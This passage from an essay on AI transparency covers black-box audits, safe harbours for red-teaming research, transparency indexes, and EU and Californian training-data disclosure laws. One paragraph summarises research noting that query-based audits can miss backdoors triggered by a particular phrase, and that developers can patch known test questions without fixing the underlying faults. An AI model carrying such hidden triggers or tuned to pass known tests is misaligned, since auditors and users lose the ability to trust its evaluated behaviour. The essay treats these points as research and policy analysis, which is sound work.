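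Facchini also proposes repeating audits when the model changes rather than on a fixed schedule. A retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint would trigger a new audit. Contracts would require providers to announce such changes and keep fixed versions stable. Auditors could also test a property across a provider's successive models, since a bias that appears in all of them probably won't vanish with the next release.

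These ideas are sensible, but the usefulness of a version record depends on how the provider defines a version. Claude Fable 5.1 gave different results in September and October although the model name in its responses stayed the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their cheap monitor to decide when a closer investigation is worthwhile. An auditor could send an hourly request for one token and use the results to decide when to run a new bias audit, which takes 5,400 requests. The monitor would raise some false alarms over changes that don't affect bias, but those would cost far less than constant re-testing.

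### What queries can't reach

Outsiders can't learn everything by querying a model, however many questions they ask. A model that can't quote a novel may still have trained on it. A company's internal models have no public API to query, and its unpublished test results aren't in the model. Queries do occasionally reveal technical secrets. Researchers have used log probabilities to work out details of closed models' internal structure, which gives companies a reason to stop reporting the probabilities that the cheapest monitoring depends on.

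*Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, argues that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit, even of behaviour. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a model that is safe only because of the filter becomes dangerous if someone removes it. Developers who know the test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

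*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more positive about queries. They work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and show how the system actually behaves. A bank needs evidence of this behavior if it wants to know whether a model treats customers with foreign names differently. Both papers treat queries as a starting point, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues have the better argument about rare and dangerous failures, which an auditor is unlikely to find through queries.

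### The legal risk of testing

Even researchers who only want to send queries need an account, and the company can close it. Its terms of service may forbid the prompts that a safety test requires, such as attempts to make a model give dangerous instructions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits. Some delayed their work, chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts.

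The team based these observations on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues. These conversations show that the fear exists, but not how common it is or how much research it has prevented. Several team members also work on the Stanford index.

They ask companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for reporting flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Companies can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts, so the team suggests letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, or at least giving suspended researchers a proper appeal.

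Companies run their own access programmes, but they choose who gets in. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Under US Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research, but these don't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

A safe harbour would be a much smaller burden on companies than disclosing their data, and it would let outsiders check some of the companies' safety claims. Its weak point is the approval process. If universities and non-profits do the vetting, independent researchers without connections to them could still be shut out.

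### Why companies keep things secret

Companies usually defend secrecy by citing security or competition. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and Google gave both for withholding its computing figures. Security is a strong reason to protect some things, such as the weights of a model that could help someone build a weapon. Liesenfeld and colleagues dismiss the security argument as a pretext because the companies' public products already cause harm. That isn't convincing, because leaked details could make a harmful product more harmful.

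Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can examine a system closely without anyone publishing it. A special API can let auditors run almost any analysis on the model's weights without letting them copy the weights. Auditors can also work in a secure room, under legal duties of confidentiality like those in other industries. These measures reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it. They also give access only to auditors the company approves, so the public would have to trust those auditors' summary.

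Competition is also a real concern, because a rival could copy an unusual training method or mixture of data. But Writer, which competes with much larger companies for business customers, still disclosed its computing power and costs. Companies could also release sensitive details when they retire a model, since rivals would have less to gain from them by then.

Companies talk less about litigation, which is probably the main obstacle to disclosing training data. US courts have reached different conclusions about whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission. Jewitt and colleagues recount that one court rejected the defence of Ross Intelligence, whose product arguably competed with Thomson Reuters, while another largely accepted Meta's defence in a case brought by authors. A company that lists its sources can't predict the legal consequences and may give evidence to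 people who want to sue.

A company that names its sources takes on a legal risk that could run to billions of dollars, while a rival that says nothing loses a few points in an index. Silence is therefore a reasonable choice for the company. Fear of regulation also encourages silence, as Liesenfeld and colleagues observe, because companies have less to fear from rules about things that nobody can see. But writers and artists need the list of sources to find out whether they have a claim at all.

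## Do public scores and disclosure laws change what companies publish?

Public scores have prompted some AI companies to publish facts they had kept private, but nobody has shown that scoring changes what companies disclose in the long run. The effect of disclosure law is easier to see. The European Union began requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data about a year before it could fine them, and several of the largest companies published theirs only around the time it gained that power. Most of those summaries are vague.

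### What companies did after the first scores

The best evidence that scoring changes what companies publish comes from the 2024 Stanford index, the first for which companies filled in their own reports. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 pieces of new information, covering an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions per company. AI21 Labs wrote its first model card for Jurassic-2, and Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough.

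The companies supplied these facts after the team asked for them, so the request probably brought out at least some of them. But some companies told the team they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were, so they might have published the same facts elsewhere. The largest group of new facts was about data workers, mostly because several companies said they used no outside workers.

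Companies also seem to have become more open about how they protect their models' weights from theft. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would adopt this and other safety practices. An earlier study found that 11 of them had published nothing about protecting weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed their protections, and Wan and colleagues say the index itself prompted some of these disclosures. Anthropic and Google answered this question, although they cited security when declining others.

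However, the two figures cover different companies. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, are in the index but never signed the American pledge. Wan and colleagues also don't say how many of the eight disclosed their protections for the first time because of the index.

Other evidence suggests that scoring has little lasting effect. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the team contacted wrote reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did, and all seven had taken part before. The average score also fell, though mostly because the team scored different companies.

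The fall in disclosure doesn't prove that scoring failed, because disclosure might have fallen further without it. Copyright lawsuits and tougher competition gave companies new reasons to withhold information during the same period. A company might also drop out of the index because it takes the index seriously and expects a poor score.

In the index's 2025 results, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, an index might lead the lowest-scoring companies to improve only until they reach the middle, though this hasn't yet happened with xAI, which scored 14.

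### A comparison that could show cause

An older audit of face recognition came closer to showing that public criticism changes behaviour. As Bommasani and colleagues recount, researchers found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii were much less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini retested those three, along with two that the first audit hadn't covered. The gaps had narrowed considerably in the original three, but in the two new systems they were about as large as those the first audit had found. If the whole industry had been improving, the two new systems should have had smaller gaps too.

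Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 and found almost no difference between companies new to the index and those scored before. But the new companies could read the questions in advance and filled in the same reports, so the two groups had received much the same treatment.

Researchers can also use interviews. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study of an index that ranked technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Interviews can reveal how an index affects a company internally, though people may misremember or exaggerate its role.

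The Stanford team could get better evidence by randomising its questions. It could write 60 new ones, publish and score 30 chosen at random, and keep the other 30 secret. A year later, it would check how many questions in each set companies had answered in public documents. Suppose the share answered rose from 30% to 50% for the published questions and from 30% to 40% for the secret ones. Scoring would then account for about 10 percentage points of the 20-point rise among the published questions.

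This design compares each company with itself, so a lawsuit or a change of strategy should affect its answers to both sets of questions about equally. It would also work with only a couple of dozen companies, too few for a trial that randomises the companies themselves. Its main weakness is that companies might answer some of the secret questions while writing about related topics, which would make scoring look less effective than it is.

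### How companies can raise a score cheaply

Bommasani and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. A company that wants more points will start with the easiest ones. In 2024, 12 of 14 companies described their models' risks and eight demonstrated some of them. Only five had evaluated unintentional harms, such as bias, and four had evaluated deliberate misuse. A score can therefore rise because companies describe more risks, even if they do no more testing. The 2024 figures don't prove that anyone was gaming the index, since companies would probably start with the easy disclosures anyway.

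Companies can also gain points with little effort by giving vague answers, which the Stanford team's generous scoring in 2024 made easier. In 2025, the team tightened several rules besides the one on capabilities. For example, a company can now claim that outsiders can repeat its tests only if it has released the code and prompts. The team's new example answers make the standard clearer, but companies can also use them to see the minimum they need to write.

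A company can also choose which model to submit. The Stanford team can't verify from outside that the submitted model is the company's flagship, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company might pick its most transparent model instead. Scoring a second model chosen by the team would reduce this risk but would take more work.

Companies can also lobby to change how much each criterion counts toward the total score, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse expected. Publishing the separate marks makes such lobbying less effective, because readers can recalculate the total.

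Stricter rules make scores harder to game but also harder to compare across years. A sensible compromise would be to tighten the rule for a question only when most companies pass with answers readers can't use.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly what the Stanford team calls foundation models. Article 53 sets four main duties for their providers, and Article 55 adds more for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

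| Duty | Who receives the information | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's training, testing and evaluation | The EU's AI Office, on request | Only those with systemic risk |
| Explain the model to companies that build on it | Those companies | Only those with systemic risk |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | The Act doesn't require publication | Yes |
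| Summarise the training content | The public | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Mainly the AI Office | Only those with systemic risk |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. It doesn't have to release the training code or data.

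Liesenfeld and Dingemanse criticised a February 2024 draft of this exemption, fearing that it would let companies escape scrutiny through open-washing. This is a real danger for regulators and for businesses that build on these models, because they lose a right to documentation. The public loses less, because it would never have seen most of that documentation. The exemption also doesn't cover the largest models, such as Llama 3.1, which is at nearly four times the threshold.

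The public summary is therefore the most important of these duties for outside auditors, and it applies to both open and closed models. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted that companies would lobby hard over what counts as "sufficiently detailed", the Act's standard for the summary. The European Commission set out what the summary must contain in a template it published in July 2025.

The European Commission's template for disclosing AI training data has three parts. According to PYMNTS, the first covers the model's name and versions, the types of data and the size of the datasets. The second covers the sources, including public datasets. The third covers processing. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that companies must describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. If they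 trained on another model's output, they must name that model.

Companies must list the top 10% of website domains by the amount of content they collected from each. A large newspaper could learn from the list whether a company had used its site, but a small blog would probably be missing. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) also criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. Open Future had proposed a stricter template, so it was likely to criticise this one, but the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* also doubts that the summaries will help copyright holders much.

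The deadlines depend on when a company released its model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, as Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports, but it has not changed these.

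The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

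The EU's voluntary Code of Practice encourages companies that sign it to consider publishing some of the documentation they prepare for regulators, but it can't compel them. Wan and colleagues found one sign of its influence in 2025. Google had added harmful manipulation, a risk the code lists, to the risks covered by its safety framework.

### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they have released to the public since January 2022, according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, any copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data. The law covers older systems without the EU's two-year delay, but "high-level"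 gives companies considerable discretion over how much detail to publish.

xAI sued California's attorney general to block the law, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, describes. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, a federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. If it wins, governments could still require disclosure from companies that want to sell to them. Bommasani and colleagues recommended this in 2024 partly because it avoids the argument about compelled speech.

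The second law, SB 53, covers safety rather than training data. It also took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new such model, including the model's intended uses and restrictions. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. They can leave out trade secrets and some security details. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

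SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. This gives document audits some legal backing, which they usually lack because an index has no power to penalize a company for lying. The law also makes the index's own influence harder to measure. It requires safety frameworks to cover risk thresholds, which seven of 13 companies disclosed in the 2025 index, and the security of unreleased weights. If more companies disclose these in the next edition, SB 53 may be the cause rather than the index.

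### What companies filed in Europe

For most of the first year, the largest companies didn't publish the EU summary. In December 2025, Open Future looked for information on the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models, all released after the duty began. It found one short passage for each, although all three companies had signed the Code of Practice. OpenAI's passage was much like its earlier description of o3's data, which had earned no point in the Stanford index.

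Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five training data summaries in March and still found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, while Microsoft's summary for a Phi model failed. Because small teams complied, it is hard to argue that the form is too burdensome for the largest companies.

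Blankvoort and Pandit continued this work at the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Blankvoort also works on the Radboud index. The lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its *GPAI Training Transparency* shows that the total had reached 80 by early December.

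This is better evidence of causation than any available for the Stanford index. For months, the duty to publish had little effect on the biggest companies, and they complied around the time fines became possible. The law also reached companies that the index hadn't. Adobe, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part in the 2025 index, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none of its 12 points for disclosing how they acquired data, but all seven have published summaries.

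The raw count exaggerates the change, however. The lab's researchers got better at finding summaries, and companies released more models that needed one. Of the 16 summaries awaiting a grade in December, 12 were Microsoft's, some of them for old models such as Phi-2, whose summaries aren't due until 2027.

The lab gives each summary two grades. As the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* explains, "transparency" means that the information is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and "usefulness" means that people can understand the training and act on what they learn. Here are some of the December grades beside each company's 2025 Stanford score, which covers many other topics and usually an older model:

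| Company and model | Transparency | Usefulness | Stanford score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ | Not eligible |
| Adobe, Firefly | C+ | B+ | Declined |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ | Declined |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 41 |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C | 18 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C | 14 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 35 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 46 |
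| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ | 31 |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ | 14 |
| IBM, Granite 4.2 | None found | None found | 95 |
| Writer, Palmyra X6 | None found | None found | 72 |

Of the 64 summaries graded by then, 15 earned a B or better for transparency and 11 earned a B or better for usefulness. All 17 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The law has therefore led these companies to publish summaries, but so far they contain little that a copyright holder or researcher could act on.

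A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The AI Office might accept a summary that the lab considers nearly useless. The framework that Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* reflects their reading of what the Act is for. Gahntz leads AI policy at Mozilla, which supported the research and wants more disclosure.

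IBM and Writer came first and second in the Stanford index, but the lab found no EU summaries for their recent models. IBM may have published many of the same facts elsewhere, since in 2025 it disclosed far more about its data than its competitors did. Still, anyone relying on the Stanford ranking would probably have expected IBM to be among the first to comply.

The lab's list of 46 models with missing summaries is preliminary and probably includes some mistakes. For example, it includes Writer's Palmyra X5, which was already the company's flagship in May 2025. If Writer was selling it in Europe by then, the summary isn't due until August 2027. Some companies may also have published summaries that the lab hasn't found. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. The AI Office could fix this by keeping a public register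 with a link to every summary.

### What an auditor can score for Mistral Large 3

Mistral Large 3 shows how much a summary can leave out. When Mistral released the model in December 2025, its documentation said the data included public web content, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and users' conversations from products such as its Le Chat assistant. Mistral later published an EU summary, which the lab graded C for both transparency and usefulness. This is roughly what an auditor could establish from the two documents, given what the lab has reported about Mistral's summaries:

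| Question | Can an auditor score it? |
|---|---|
| Which model does the summary cover? | Yes, Mistral writes separate summaries for models in the same family |
| What kinds of data did Mistral use? | Yes, in broad terms |
| Which products supplied users' data? | Partly, as Mistral named two examples |
| How much data did it use? | At best within a broad range |
| Which crawler collected the web pages? | No, Mistral left out the crawler's name |
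| Which websites did it crawl? | No, the lab had found no company that listed them by August 2026 |
| Is a particular book or article in the data? | No |
| Are Mistral's answers true? | No |

Website owners usually block a crawler by naming it in a file on their site, which they can't do if the company doesn't disclose the name. The Stanford index has a question about this, and Mistral would fail it. The list of websites would also matter for the Radboud index, which currently gives an open mark for a list of data sources. A company that filled in the template properly might therefore earn an open mark without releasing any data.

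Other companies leave different gaps. Most say they used Common Crawl but don't name the version, which a publisher would need to look up whether its pages were included. Google uses one summary for whole families of models, even though it trained the models differently. Anthropic writes that it collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft writes that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content. An auditor can't tell from this wording what either company did for a given model.

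California's summaries seem no better. Orr describes OpenAI's summary as a list of broad types of data that doesn't explicitly tell copyright holders whether their work is included. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* says Anthropic's summary obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law. That criticism is somewhat more credible because its author is sympathetic to AI companies on copyright and dislikes parts of AB 2013.

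### Who should a disclosure be for?

Orr doubts that longer lists of data would fix the problem. A list shows what a company used but not why, and Orr argues that the reasons matter more for holding companies to account. For example, outsiders don't know how the web crawlers run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI select pages. Earlier research found that such selection can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites.

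That is a good argument for researchers who study bias, but a weaker one for authors, who need the list first. People who disagree about what companies should disclose often seem to have different readers in mind.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should identify who a report is for and what decisions those readers have to make. Investors need information about financial risks, governments need evidence for policy, and civil society groups need to know how a company affects people. For instance, Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models are meant to help governments, security teams and other AI developers spot similar threats. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a client of Allison-Hope's that has drafted disclosure recommendations aimed largely at investors.

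*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that researchers helped bring about the European and Californian laws partly by calling for "nutrition facts" for AI. A food label helps someone with an allergy because it names the ingredient they must avoid. A label that said only "various foods from several suppliers" would be accurate but wouldn't help them, and many training-data summaries are similarly vague.

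Designing disclosures for a particular audience is risky because companies could choose the readers who are easiest to satisfy. A report written for investors might leave out the pay of data workers unless it threatened profits. Disclosures also have uses nobody planned. If honest summaries showed that every company had trained on nearly the same web pages, as Open Future suspects, the summaries might do little for individual authors but could still help governments decide whether AI companies should pay collectively for the public information they depend on.

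The regulator should therefore decide who the summaries are for and require at least the information those readers need. The AI Office intends to revise its template over time, and it could test each part with the intended users. Before accepting a summary, it could ask a website owner to find the crawler's name and block that crawler, and ask a publisher to check whether its pages were in the version of Common Crawl that the company used.
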